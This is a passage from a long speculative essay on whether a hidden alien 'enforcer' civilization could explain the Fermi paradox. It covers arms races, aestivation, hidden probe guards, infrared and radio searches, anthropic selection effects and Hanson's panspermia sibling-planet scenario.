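Lanchester's square law, the model of warfare that Sandberg and colleagues use, illustrates why neither side would want to stop arming. If 1,100 probes fight 1,000 equally good ones, the larger force wins with about 460 left. A 10 percent lead therefore decides the battle, and the side that is behind has a strong reason to catch up. Such an arms race could consume asteroids and planets across the galaxy, so a split might end the silence even if both factions still wanted to preserve it.

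A rival could also come from outside. Hanson estimates in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that had long dominated Earth's civilization would have to compete with expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. An enforcer several billion years old may already have met some. Sandberg and colleagues likewise think that if we live inside one large, old domain, others probably exist, and the civilization controlling ours needs a plan for meeting them.

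They expect the two sides to be almost equally strong, with the same mature technology and similar resources within reach. After a million years, each side can use only the resources it owns within a million light-years of the point of contact, and a nearly flat border divides that region nearly in half.

If neither side attacks, the border forms where the two expansions meet. If both expand at half the speed of light and one started 10 million years earlier, every point on the border is 5 million light-years farther from the older civilization's home than from the younger one's, so the border curves around the younger domain. This gives the smaller side a slight disadvantage, although Sandberg and colleagues think an early settlement might make it irrelevant.

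A threat to destroy the resources an invader wants could keep such a border stable, but it would not deter every rival. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a civilization that cares above all about reducing suffering and meets one that plans to maintain a great deal of it. The first would be glad to see the second's resources destroyed. The expansion of the universe will eventually separate distant domains permanently, but our small group of galaxies will not be fully cut off from the nearby Virgo supercluster for about 100 billion years.

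In a 2022 post in *Our Future*, Hanson describes how neighbouring civilizations could stop being equally strong. One with a strong government could tax its interior for millions of years and send the proceeds to the border. Its neighbour might then face a far larger force and surrender without a fight. Hanson thinks that moving large resources faster than about 2 percent of the speed of light may itself take an extreme amount of resources, but an advance at that speed would still cross the Milky Way's disk in 5 million years. Where three domains meet, two could also join forces against the third.

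Hanson is less worried about wars between quiet civilizations. If they spread to preserve nature and prevent loud civilizations from arising, they should have similar goals and little reason to fight. A loud neighbour would be more dangerous because it would have turned its planets into useful equipment, while the enforcer would have left most of its own untouched.

The enforcer would have some warning. If a loud civilization started 100 million light-years away and spread at half the speed of light, its light would arrive 100 million years before its ships. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the warning would be about 1 million years. That would still be enough time to build a large defence, but the work might make the enforcer conspicuous.

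### Central control and its decay

Hanson argues in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that only a strong and lasting central government could stop every part of a civilization from expanding. He expects many civilizations to want one so they can manage problems such as war, overpopulation and unwelcome changes in values. Independent colonies would threaten that control because they could grow without limit, adopt other values and eventually outcompete the home system.

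Distance makes it difficult for the government to control its colonies. Colonists can't wait for approval from home, and giving them an equal say would slow every decision enormously. The risk that a colony permanently escapes control grows as colonies become more numerous, distant and advanced. One reader of the essay pointed out that a governor and garrison 25 light-years away would wait generations for supplies or replacements, and asked why they would keep obeying.

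Hanson therefore expects such a government to be tempted to ban interstellar settlement beyond a limit it can manage. This is a problem for the enforcer argument, because an enforcer has to spread its own machines everywhere to stop others from spreading. The governments most determined to prevent expansion may also be the least willing to launch a galaxy-wide police force. They might do it if they feared foreign rivals more than their own machines, or trusted machines more than colonists.

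Hanson also expects a government that survives for millions of years to decay. Organizations, and even software, tend to become more complicated and less flexible as they age. Competition usually replaces them with simpler rivals, but a government that forbids rivals prevents this. Rules would accumulate, and officials far from home would have little freedom to respond to anything their instructions did not cover. Hanson's evidence is mostly from human empires, firms and bureaucracies, none of which lasted anywhere near the millions of years an enforcer would need to.

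Machines with a fixed program might avoid accumulating rules, since nobody would be adding any. But they would have to deal with each new civilization by following a plan written before it existed. The makers could keep the goal fixed but let the guards invent new tactics and practise against simulated newcomers, which would replace some of the missing competition. The guards would then need a reliable way to tell a better tactic from a change of goal, and to agree on the answer with neighbours that had invented their own tactics.

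## Whether an enforcer could police the galaxy without being seen

An enforcer could stop every other civilization from expanding and still fail to explain the silence, because astronomers might see the enforcer itself. It has to be able to stop others while remaining hard to detect. A civilization living in a few asteroids would be very hard to detect but unable to stop anyone.

### Why an enforcer might stay quiet

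An enforcer that fills one galaxy might hide because it fears rivals in others. It can't be sure how strong they are, and if they can see it, they can work out where it is and roughly how much energy it uses. To hide from them, it must have been quiet from the start. Light from a loud period takes only about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, but observers 100 million light-years away would see the enforcer as it was 100 million years ago. If it once built huge swarms of solar collectors and then dismantled them, we might see nothing while those observers still saw the swarms.

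An enforcer might also want planets to stay natural. Silence would then be part of its goal, and it would avoid the projects it forbids to others.

An unseen enforcer may not be trying to hide. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) suggests that silence could be a side effect of an artificial entity using its resources efficiently. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes a civilization that does most of its computing in a few efficient places and sends nearby stars probes and archives that take few resources to make. Such a civilization could be widespread while using very little energy in most systems.

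### Waiting for a colder universe

The most detailed proposal is that old civilizations are saving their resources for a colder future. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, after the summer counterpart of hibernation. They assume that these civilizations want to compute as much as possible, because almost any goal benefits from processing information. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, called Landauer's limit:

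E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A computer can avoid most erasures by keeping enough information to undo each step, but it still has to erase the errors that accumulate.

The background radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, at which erasing a bit takes about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. As the universe expands, the temperature will fall to about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin over roughly 1.4 trillion years. The same energy will then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth could then power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today.

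Real machines would probably gain less from waiting, though the gain would still be large. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum tunnelling replaces heat as the main source of errors, so further cooling may not help. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, when a joule will erase about 270 million times as many bits as it does now.

Aestivation explains the silence only if the sleeping civilization doesn't need to do anything conspicuous to protect its resources. A star loses only about 0.07 percent of its mass as radiation over its lifetime, so a civilization that could turn any matter into energy would lose little by letting the stars shine. But one that could use only fusion would lose more than a tenth of its potential energy, and would have good reason to enclose the stars or put them out.

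Some aestivators would also want to stop galaxies from colliding, because collisions scatter matter. Diverting a galaxy over a billion years would take about 500 trillion times the Sun's output, more than 10,000 times the light of the Milky Way. Nobody has seen anything like this. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any aestivators nearby either have little use for the extra matter or care only about their own region.

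### What is left of the aestivation argument

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a civilization gains nothing at present by waiting. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, out of a computer's memory and into something else. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that this entropy has to go into the background radiation, so the sky's temperature matters. But the universe is full of objects that can still absorb entropy.

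A civilization with a hot object and a cold one can run an engine between them to erase bits, moving the entropy into the cold object until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the objects are from equilibrium at the start, regardless of the temperature of the sky. An ideal engine wastes nothing, so running it now rather than later doesn't reduce the total computation the civilization can do.

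Even a civilization with no temperature differences left could make new ones. It could seal some of today's background radiation in an insulated container, wait for the sky outside to cool, trap some of the colder radiation in a second container, and run an engine between the two. A civilization gains by waiting to compute only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference.

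In that remaining case, waiting does help, and the gain grows in proportion to how cold the sky becomes. But the case requires the civilization's matter to have settled to an even temperature, and the Milky Way is full of hot stars in cold space, so aestivation in its original form does not explain why a civilization would be inactive today.

There is still a reason to use little power. Bennett and colleagues point out that computers waste more energy per operation when they run faster, although running too slowly leaves more time for errors. A civilization with a limited energy supply might therefore compute slowly, which could make its computers dim.

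Their reply also gives a civilization a reason to control as much matter as possible and to prevent waste. A star shining into cold space wastes a very large temperature difference, so a civilization that cared only about computation might well enclose its stars. Fear of rivals and a wish to preserve nature are therefore safer motives to assume for an enforcer than saving energy for computation.

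Sleeping makers would still need guards that are awake. Garrett (2026) argues in *Slysh haloes* that aestivation in general requires somebody to monitor and maintain the equipment.

### Hanson's objection

An enforcer's machines might have good reasons to settle the systems they visit, which would make them conspicuous. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, asked why probes sent to destroy other life would not also settle those systems if doing so took little effort. Settling would strengthen the probes, and they would run little risk of retaliation if they could hide where they came from.

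Settlers would probably change their surroundings. Hanson notes that a small amount of nuclear waste dropped into a star would visibly alter its spectrum. Settlers might also turn a star's asteroids into solar collectors, and within a million years they might enclose the star or take it apart. We would have noticed if they had dismantled Jupiter, rebuilt most of our asteroid belt or aggressively settled most of the nearby stars while leaving us alone. But natural processes explain astronomers' observations very well.

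Hanson raised a similar objection to the idea that civilizations keep nature preserves. A civilization might leave some planets alone to learn from them, but it would learn less from each additional preserve. Groups that used the planets' resources would outcompete groups that didn't, and keeping poachers out of so much space would take a lot of effort.

The best answer to these arguments is that an enforcer has removed the competition they depend on. Hanson expects expansion from societies that are "internally-competitive" enough for many members to act on their own views. Where there is only one power, nobody gains an advantage by using an asteroid first. A guard already in the system can keep newcomers away from the asteroid and leave it untouched.

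Extra guards may also add little, since about a dozen per solar system would almost certainly catch every probe if they could see out to 50 astronomical units. More machines also bring more copying errors and more potential rebels. The asteroids remain available for building more guards in an emergency.

Hanson's objection is weaker against guards that share a fixed limit on their numbers than against probes that compete with one another. But that limit would fail if the enforcer split or met a well-armed rival, because an arms race would then force the guards to multiply.

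### Enough guards to police, few enough to hide

In *Hunters in the dark*, Sandberg and Armstrong found that deadly probes face a conflict between being numerous enough to catch every breakout and discreet enough to escape notice. The same conflict applies to guards that only prevent expansion.

An enforcer's energy use would rarely give it away. Suppose it keeps 63,000 guards in every system, the poster's figure if each probe needs its own interceptor, and each guard uses a billion watts. The guards in one system would together use about three times as much power as humanity. Garrett estimates that existing observations of nearby stars could reveal cold machinery using about 10²⁰ watts, over a million times more than those guards would use.

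The greater danger is that the inhabitants find a guard in their own system, since one discovery would be enough to end the silence. For illustration, suppose they have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of finding any particular guard. With ten guards, the chance that they find at least one in a century is 0.1 percent. With 7,400, the number required if guards can see only 5 astronomical units, it is 52 percent, and with 63,000 it is 99.8 percent.

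Making the guards smaller might not make the enforcer harder to detect. A guard with a telescope half as wide can see a given probe only half as far away, so the enforcer needs eight times as many guards. If the whole guard is half as wide, we can also see it only half as far away, which cuts the volume in which we could find it to an eighth. About as many guards would therefore be within range of our telescopes as before.

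The guards' main advantage is that they can stay still and hidden while their targets have to move. A probe leaving at high speed needs a powerful engine or launcher, and it has to brake at the other end. A guard can wait under the surface of an asteroid with only a small telescope exposed. By watching for engines and launchers, it can detect its targets from much farther away than they can detect it.

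The enforcer would be far more visible when it acted, but it might act only rarely. If it intervened against 1,000 civilizations over a billion years and each operation took a century, the chance that one was under way at any given time would be about 1 in 10,000. The chance would be higher if the enforcer let civilizations live under a ban.

### Searches for waste heat in the Milky Way

A Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors around a star, absorbs starlight and gives off the energy as infrared radiation. In *Project Hephaistos I*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2022) looked for stars that were too faint in visible light and too bright in the infrared. Among about 270,000 stars within 330 light-years, fewer than 1 in 50,000 could have a Dyson sphere near room temperature that captures 90 percent of the star's light. Among 290 million stars within 16,000 light-years, the limit was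 weaker, about 1 in 1,250, because distant Dyson spheres are harder to detect. Both limits include stars that resemble Dyson spheres for natural reasons.

The project later examined about 5 million stars and picked out seven candidates, all red dwarfs. *Project Hephaistos III* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) found that the stars themselves were ordinary and could not explain the extra infrared light. *Project Hephaistos IV* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) then reported James Webb Space Telescope observations of two of the candidates. In both cases, the infrared light came from a distant galaxy almost directly behind the star.

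The original search team had judged such alignments too rare to explain most of the candidates. They applied the odds only to the 200,000 stars with infrared detections, but some of those stars may have been detected only because a galaxy lay behind them. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports that three other candidates have radio sources nearby, which also suggests background galaxies. The paper cites an estimate that dusty galaxies are common enough to explain all seven candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues consider this possible, although nobody has counted the faint galaxies it would require.

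Searches like these could have found an enforcer that built large collectors around many nearby stars. They could easily have missed one with a single headquarters on the far side of the galaxy, or one with only small guards.

Most of them also look for objects between about 100 and 600 kelvin. Garrett argues that computers may run much colder, since a joule erases thirty times as many bits at 10 kelvin as at room temperature. However, a machine giving off heat at 12 kelvin needs about 425 square metres of surface for every watt. A cold computer using 10²⁰ watts would need about 80 million times the Earth's surface area, so it might not be faint.

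Archived observations of several hundred nearby stars might already show an enforcer's computing centre, but Garrett cautions that they don't rule one out until somebody reanalyses the data. A guard post consisting of a single trillion-watt machine 65 light-years away would be roughly 200 million times too faint to detect.

### Searches in other galaxies

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) discusses searches by Griffith's team in 2015, by Lacki in 2016, and by Huang, Tao and Zhang in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026). None of the four searches, including the paper's own, has found a galaxy whose heat can't be explained without technology.

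| Search | Galaxies | What it could have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Griffith (2015) | about 100,000 | warm collectors using at least 50 to 80 percent of a galaxy's starlight |
| Lacki (2016) | about 3 million | a completely enclosed galaxy barely warmer than the background radiation |
| Huang and colleagues (2026) | 19,617 | typically, waste heat above 1.7 to 2.9 percent of the Milky Way's starlight |
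| Curtis and colleagues (2026) | 129 | collectors using 4 to 5 percent of the starlight in galaxies with little star formation |

Huang and colleagues conclude that at most about 1 in 6,200 nearby galaxies turns more than 21 percent of a Milky Way's worth of starlight into heat near room temperature. They treated all the infrared light they measured as possible waste heat, so their method can't identify a civilization. They also excluded galaxies whose colours suggest rapid star formation or an active black hole, and a heavily industrialized galaxy might have similar colours.

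Curtis and colleagues used a more discriminating method on a much smaller sample. Collectors dim a galaxy's visible light and add infrared light. Ordinary dust does this too, but it also reddens the light of glowing gas. The team fitted each galaxy's brightness at 24 wavelengths with a model of its stars, gas, dust and central black hole. Adding collectors to the model did not improve the fit for any galaxy. They also added artificial signals to the data to check that the method would find them.

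In galaxies with little star formation and no dominant black hole, the typical upper limit was 0.3 percent of the starlight. In a galaxy like ours, an enforcer could use about 17 billion times humanity's present power in each of 100 billion systems and stay below that limit. These searches could therefore find a civilization that ran its whole galaxy on starlight, but would miss a police force many times larger than the poster requires.

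### Radio signals and objects in the Solar System

In 2020, the radio search Breakthrough Listen reported finding no artificial signals from 1,327 nearby stars. It could have detected transmitters sending between 2 and 9 trillion watts in all directions, or weaker ones aimed at us. Such a search might find an enforcer that broadcast its rules openly, provided that the broadcast was on the frequencies being searched and arrived during the observations.

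Guards could talk to one another by infrared laser without being overheard. A beam that starts a metre wide would still be narrower than the distance from the Earth to the Sun after travelling 4 light-years, and anyone outside it would see almost nothing.

An enforcer with slow ships needs a post in nearly every system, so the best place to look for one may be our own Solar System. Hanson concedes that small colonies in the asteroid belt would be hard to detect. A camera in lunar orbit has photographed most of the Moon in enough detail to show objects a few metres across. A large base on the surface should therefore be visible in the photographs, but a buried one would not be.

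Small objects farther away are much harder to find. A guard one metre wide in the asteroid belt that reflected sunlight like a typical asteroid would be about 100 times fainter than the faintest objects in the Hubble Space Telescope's deepest images. If only ten guards were scattered within 50 astronomical units of the Sun, the nearest would typically be about 20 astronomical units from us and nearly a million times too faint for Hubble to see.

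## What our own existence rules out

A guard hidden in the asteroid belt would have had a close view of the Earth, so what it allowed to happen here is evidence of its policy. Crawford (2026) points out in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* that nobody ever took over the Earth for their own purposes, since humans would not have evolved here if they had. There was plenty of time for a takeover. The galaxy's rocky planets are about 7 billion years old on average, so if civilizations elsewhere took as long to appear as ours did, they had an average lead of 2.5 billion years over us.

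An enforcer that prevents complex life would have failed here again and again. Animals have lived on Earth for more than 500 million years, and a machine that visited every 100,000 years would have found them about 5,000 times. They would have had even odds of surviving only if each visit had at most a 1 in 7,000 chance of wiping them out. An enforcer that acts only against toolmakers would have had about 30 chances to wipe out our ancestors, and it would have had to fail almost 98 percent of the time for them to have even odds of surviving.

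An enforcer that waits for radio and then kills would have left Earth alone until about 1900, but humans have now used radio for more than a century. Only an enforcer that lets civilizations live would account for Earth's history without luck or delay.

IFLScience describes another of Brin's suggestions, that deadly probes might have caused some of Earth's past mass extinctions, including the one that killed the dinosaurs. The long intervals between extinctions would be the time another civilization takes to arise and spread its probes. Brin probably meant this as a thought experiment. If the dinosaur extinction was an attempt to prevent intelligence, it had the opposite effect, because it made room for mammals, including the ancestors of the humans who later built radios.

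### The case against deadly probes

According to *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), Brin considered deadly probes one of only two explanations that fit the observations without assuming that all civilizations happen to behave alike. Sandberg and Armstrong cited human survival as evidence against such probes. Efficient probes should have destroyed us by now, while inefficient ones should have let some other civilization escape and fill the galaxy, which would then not be silent.

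One possible explanation for our existence is that the probes missed us. Suppose 10,000 civilizations would reach our stage if left alone, and the probes miss 1 percent of them. That leaves 100 civilizations like ours. Each can have at most a 0.7 percent chance of breaking out if there is to be an even chance that none of them does. The probes would have to be unreliable until a civilization had radio and very reliable after that. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 is easier to reconcile with the silence, because we might then be the only civilization they missed.

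Another possibility is that the Earth is in an unusual place that the probes do not cover. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) simulates a galaxy in which each inhabited planet sends out a set number of colonies and then stops. In one run, a small civilization survived inside a galaxy that a much larger one dominated. The larger civilization's planets had already sent out all their colonies or had no suitable planets nearby. In this model, one civilization could hold the whole galaxy indefinitely only if each planet could send out an unlimited number of colonies.

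An enforcer that keeps replacing its guards should leave fewer gaps, and those gaps would move. Neighbouring stars drift about 100 light-years apart every million years, and the Sun has circled the galaxy about 20 times since it formed. An unguarded region could have sheltered the Earth for a while, but probably not for billions of years.

The remaining possibility is that the probes have not arrived yet. If they are responding to our radio signals and travel at a tenth of the speed of light, any that started within 11 light-years should be here 120 years after our first signals. Only about a dozen star systems are that close, so probes from farther away could still be coming. But an enforcer that slow would let other civilizations escape. In the poster's containment model, about 2 percent of civilizations launch their own probes within 120 years, which would be about 20 out of 1,000.

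The probes might instead be part of a first wave that is still crossing the galaxy. That would explain our survival, but it would also mean they have done nothing to keep our part of the galaxy quiet.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

Only survivors can consider the question, which complicates using our survival as evidence. Suppose deadly probes destroy 9,999 out of every 10,000 civilizations. Everyone still alive would find that their own civilization had survived, however efficient the probes were.

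Observers exist only where suppression has failed, was lenient or has not happened yet. Our evidence is therefore subject to a selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers to report them. Our survival rules out an enforcer that prevents intelligence everywhere, but it cannot by itself rule out one that sometimes fails.

The same effect could hide some of the breakouts. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) considers a universe in which civilizations are rare but quickly fill the regions around them. Humans could arise only where this expansion had not yet reached, so they would see no sign of it nearby, even if most of the universe was full. If inefficient probes had let a rival fill the Milky Way long ago, the rival would probably have taken the Earth too, and humans would not have arisen to observe the silence.

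However, the selection effect does not hide breakouts in distant galaxies. Humans could exist here even if a galaxy 100 million light-years away were full of solar collectors. If careless probes had let loud civilizations fill 1 percent of galaxies, the search by Huang and colleagues should have included about 200 such galaxies. Instead, they concluded that at most about 1 in 6,200 nearby galaxies could be using starlight on such a scale.

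If every galaxy would otherwise produce 10,000 expanding civilizations, this limit means fewer than 1 in 62 million can have broken out in this conspicuous way. Even if the probes missed one civilization per galaxy until it reached our stage, its chance of breaking out later would still be less than 1 in 6,200. The search might have missed a less wasteful breakout, and some galaxies may have no enforcer because they have no civilizations. But if civilizations are common everywhere, somebody must be stopping nearly all of them, including those that get as far as we have.

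The selection effect therefore makes deadly probes consistent with our existence only if they can fail to stop a civilization from building radios but almost never fail to stop it from expanding. To a civilization at our stage, this would look much like a policy of letting civilizations live but banning them from expanding.

It is less clear how much our existence favours a tolerant enforcer over a deadly one that occasionally fails. Suppose the tolerant enforcer's galaxy produces 1,000 civilizations at our stage and the deadly one's produces only one. Under a rule called the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers it puts in our position, so the odds of a tolerant enforcer over a deadly one rise by a factor of 1,000. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, we reason as if picked at random from the observers who actually exist.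 If we compare only civilizations at our stage, and all of them see a quiet sky, the larger number makes no difference.

Magnus Vinding uses a similar count in *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures*. If one civilization sends probes to observe 1,000 others at our stage, a civilization that knows only that it is one of the 1,001 has a 1,000 in 1,001 chance of being observed. Vinding concludes that anyone who finds it plausible that our descendants will watch younger civilizations should find it at least as plausible that somebody is watching us. But the count assumes that such a galaxy exists, so it does not show that one is likely. Giving extra weight to hypotheses with many observers would also favour a galaxy where civilizations are common and all stay at home.

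### How long the tolerance could last

An enforcer might let a civilization live in order to learn from it. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that any advanced civilization would want to protect itself and to collect information. Shipping materials between stars would cost more than the materials are worth, but information is easy to send. Each planet's biology, inventions and art would be different, and an older civilization could study them for thousands of years, in secret to avoid changing them.

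Lane proposes covering the galaxy with probes, each at the centre of a region 100 light-years in radius. A launch of 50 probes, followed by three rounds in which each builds ten more, would produce 50,000 of them. Travelling at an average of 1% of the speed of light, they would be in place within about 5 million years. They would then send other probes to watch any planet that seemed likely to produce a civilization.

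Those observers would have to leave early. At the same average speed, a trip of 100 light-years takes 10,000 years, so an observer sent at the first sign of farming on Earth might only now be arriving. Lane suggests that signs of complex life might be enough to prompt a visit, which would give the observers hundreds of millions of years to get here.

In Lane's proposal, the older civilization tolerates a younger one at first, but destroys it once it has advanced so far that the danger outweighs the value of its information. Until then, the younger one could not tell this policy from a kinder one. Our history so far is equally compatible with an enforcer that plans to destroy us, confine us or eventually invite us to join it.

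Anyone who argues that an enforcer tolerates our existence must therefore accept that it will not let us expand freely. It will either keep us from spreading or let us join it under its rules. If humans could send self-replicating probes to other stars whenever they liked, any earlier civilization could have done the same, and the enforcer would not explain the silence.

An enforcer has to impose its limit before we launch self-replicating probes, unless it is sure of catching them. The ordinary zoo hypothesis has no such deadline. A Centauri Dreams article on galactic nature preserves remarks that nobody knows what level of technology zookeepers might want us to reach before they make contact. They could always wait longer.

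Nothing humans have done so far would necessarily trigger the limit. Five spacecraft are on their way out of the Solar System, but none can copy itself, and our radio signals are far too weak to make us loud. Under the poster's assumptions, if humans became detectable in 1900, they would have about a two in three chance of launching self-replicating probes between 2056 and 2157. Vinding roughly estimates that, at current rates of growth, humans could reach the physical limits of computing within about 250 years, and suggests that an older civilization might want to stop us before our technology equalled its own.

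A cautious enforcer would have had to be ready much sooner. Under the containment model, an enforcer that wanted to keep the total risk from 1,000 civilizations to 1 percent would have had 69 years to stop us, and that time would have run out in 1969. Since nobody has visibly stopped us, an enforcer with this standard must already have guards in or near the Solar System, watching closely enough that they can wait. Anyone who defends the hypothesis but puts the nearest guard hundreds of light-years away has to explain why the enforcer can accept such a slow response.

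Humans might first encounter the limit as a warning, an invitation or the unexplained loss of a spacecraft. It would probably not affect a settlement on Mars, but it would have to prevent any project that could launch large numbers of probes, such as dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors. Lane argues that progress in artificial intelligence could quickly make humans more dangerous, in which case they would reach the limit sooner.

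A successful launch would be strong evidence against an enforcer. The guards could still catch a probe when it brakes or starts to copy itself, so the best evidence would be a report that it had built working copies at another star. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe would take 42 years to reach the nearest star, and its report would take another four to come back. One success could be a rare mistake by the guards, but a growing network of human probes would show that nobody was enforcing a ban here.

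### Life on sibling planets

An enforcer that watches the Earth has to live close enough to reach it, yet astronomers see no civilizations in millions of other galaxies. Hanson's essay *UFOs* offers a possible explanation for why aliens might be here now even though the universe looks empty, in case some UFO reports are sightings of them. Those reports motivated his explanation but are not evidence that it is true. Crawford finds no persuasive evidence that such sightings involve alien technology, and no logical reason to connect unexplained phenomena with aliens.

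In Hanson's story, life began on a planet he calls Eden and evolved there for billions of years. An impact then knocked a rock carrying living things into space, and after millions of years it reached the cloud of gas and young stars where the Sun was forming. According to *Pondering Panspermia*, the thousands of stars in that nursery mixed closely for 100 million years within a region only 1 to 3 parsecs across. Other rocks could have carried life between those stars' planets before the stars drifted apart.

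Life then evolved separately on each of these sibling planets, and one produced a civilization millions of years before Earth did. The civilization looked for its sibling stars and travelled to them. It has a rule against large visible changes to the galaxy, probably enforced by a strong central government, and it wants humans to obey the rule too. Hanson supposes that it would rather have us comply willingly than kill or enslave us, since it could have done either already and hasn't.

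A nearby enforcer would be much less of a coincidence if life reached the Earth and its siblings from the same source. Hanson estimates that civilizations as advanced as ours arise only about once per million galaxies. If they arose independently, the chance of finding another in our own galaxy would be about one in a million. If they were common enough to make a neighbour likely, the galaxies around us should contain many more, and somebody would have to keep all of those quiet as well. With a shared source, one civilization could have a close neighbour even though the nearest unrelated one was many galaxies away. The enforcer would then have to explain only the silence in our galaxy, because the rarity of life would explain it elsewhere.

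The enforcer's work would also be easier, because it would have to watch only the planets around its sibling stars, not every system in the galaxy. To keep the total risk of a breakout at 1 percent, it could allow a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure with each of ten possible rivals, but only 1 in 100,000 with each of 1,000. It would probably have a long lead, too. If a sibling planet began 4.5 billion years ago, needed six hard steps and has completed them by now, it did so about 640 million years ago on average.

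In *Four Cases for Panspermia*, Hanson argues that life was more likely to get this far if it started on Eden. If life had to pass twelve hard steps and Eden doubled the time available, the power law for hard steps makes success 2¹², or 4,096, times as likely as on Earth alone. This figure includes every way of dividing the steps between the two planets. Passing exactly six on each is 924 times as likely as passing all twelve on Earth.

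Hanson also notes that the Sun seems to have formed in a large nursery, which would have offered a drifting rock more places to land. But he concedes that rocks probably very rarely carry living organisms to other planets, and calls this a strong argument against the idea. The organisms would have to survive the impact that launched them, the journey and the landing. If living planets seed fewer than one other planet for every 4,096 of them, the advantage Hanson calculated disappears.

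The six steps on Earth cause a further problem, because the sibling planets would have had to pass them too. Suppose the nursery seeded 10,000 planets and each step takes, on average, twice the 4.5 billion years available. The chance that at least one sibling has completed all six by now is about 13 percent. If each step takes, on average, ten times the available time, the chance falls to about 1 in 80,000. Hanson's story therefore works best if the most unlikely steps happened on Eden and the later ones were fairly easy.

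## Whether one enforcer removes the need for all civilizations to behave alike

In Hanson's story of sibling planets, one government decides whether our galaxy stays quiet. In most other explanations where civilizations are common, each civilization decides for itself, which is what Hart objected to.

His objection has a simple mathematical form. If k civilizations decide independently, and each has a probability q of staying quiet, the probability that all of them stay quiet is

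q^k

For q = 0.99 and k = 1,000, this is about 0.00004, or 1 in 23,000.

The real k could be far larger. Crawford considers the most optimistic version of the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations by multiplying the star formation rate by a series of fractions. If every suitable star produces a civilization, one appears in the galaxy each year, and about 10 billion have appeared so far. For an even chance that all of them stayed quiet, each could have had at most a 1 in 14 billion chance of becoming loud.

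In their paper on the zoo hypothesis, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) concluded that other civilizations are either extremely rare in the galaxy or deliberately hiding from us. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, they point out that the hidden ones would all need to agree on the same rules, perhaps for billions of years. An agreement among our neighbours would not be enough, because stars drift and our neighbours change. For this reason, Crawford has since leaned toward the view that civilizations are rare. He calls the assumption that many civilizations would follow the same rules the "monocultural fallacy", a term from a 2014 paper by Wright and colleagues.

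The formula may give too low a chance because it treats civilizations' decisions as independent. Civilizations face the same physics and may have the same reasons to stay quiet. If we know nothing about q and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average of q^k is 1/(k + 1). For 1,000 civilizations, that is 1 in 1,001, about 23 times the chance with q fixed at 0.99. The difference comes from values of q very close to 1, which would be correct if, for example, travel between stars were practically impossible. With 10 billion civilizations, the chance falls to about 1 in 10 billion.

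Natural selection could also make civilizations alike. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that evolution on a cosmic scale may tend to eliminate species that advertise themselves. The survivors would then all be quiet without having agreed to be. But someone would have to destroy the conspicuous species before they spread, and stay inconspicuous while doing so.

### Convergence by force

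Sandberg and colleagues suggest that old civilizations lie dormant. They admit that this explanation, too, at first seems to require all civilizations to behave alike, because one unusual civilization, or one group within it, would be enough to break the silence. They answer that "cultural convergence can be enforced". A large, old civilization could prevent certain behaviour by its own members and by younger civilizations within its reach. If its domain were very large, its inhabitants would see silence in every direction and might conclude that everyone in the universe behaves alike, even if others were breaking the rule far away.

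According to Centauri Dreams, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch also noted that a single early civilization, like the one in Bracewell's argument about pre-emption, could impose its rules on all later ones. The galaxy could then be full of technological societies and still be quiet.

With an enforcer, the probability of silence inside its domain is

a × b

where a is the chance that the first civilization to expand is a quiet, tolerant enforcer, and b is the chance that it then succeeds until now. If a is 1 percent and b is 10 percent, the result is 0.1 percent. That is low, but it does not shrink automatically as civilizations become more numerous. If each civilization has a 99 percent chance of staying quiet by itself, an enforcer is the likelier explanation once there are more than about 690 of them. With fewer, voluntary restraint is likelier. If q is completely unknown, the changeover comes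 at about 1,000.

However, b also depends on k. If the guards have a chance f of failing with each civilization, they stop all k of them with probability (1 − f)^k, which has the same form as Hart's objection. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 was low enough for 1,000 civilizations, but it would have to fall to 1 in a trillion for Crawford's 10 billion.

With an enforcer, the region's quiet therefore depends on the reliability of one police force rather than on the motives of many civilizations. This is an improvement because the enforcer can add guards, test them and learn from close calls, while nobody can adjust the motives of a civilization that does not exist yet.

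*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* criticizes the related idea that a universal technological ceiling stops every civilization from becoming conspicuous as "strong, contrived and unfounded". An enforcer could impose a ceiling even if no natural one existed, but only inside its domain.

### What the one civilization has to be like

Here a is the probability that the first civilization to expand wants silence, is willing to police others and lets them live. If each trait had a 20 percent chance given the ones before it, a would be 0.8 percent.

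The first civilization to expand will also tend to be more eager for territory or resources than a typical one, because those that prefer to stay home don't expand and the most eager of the rest tend to leave earliest. An enforcer that expands only to prevent trouble may start later than a civilization that wants to use every star. It could still come first if head starts are hundreds of millions of years long.

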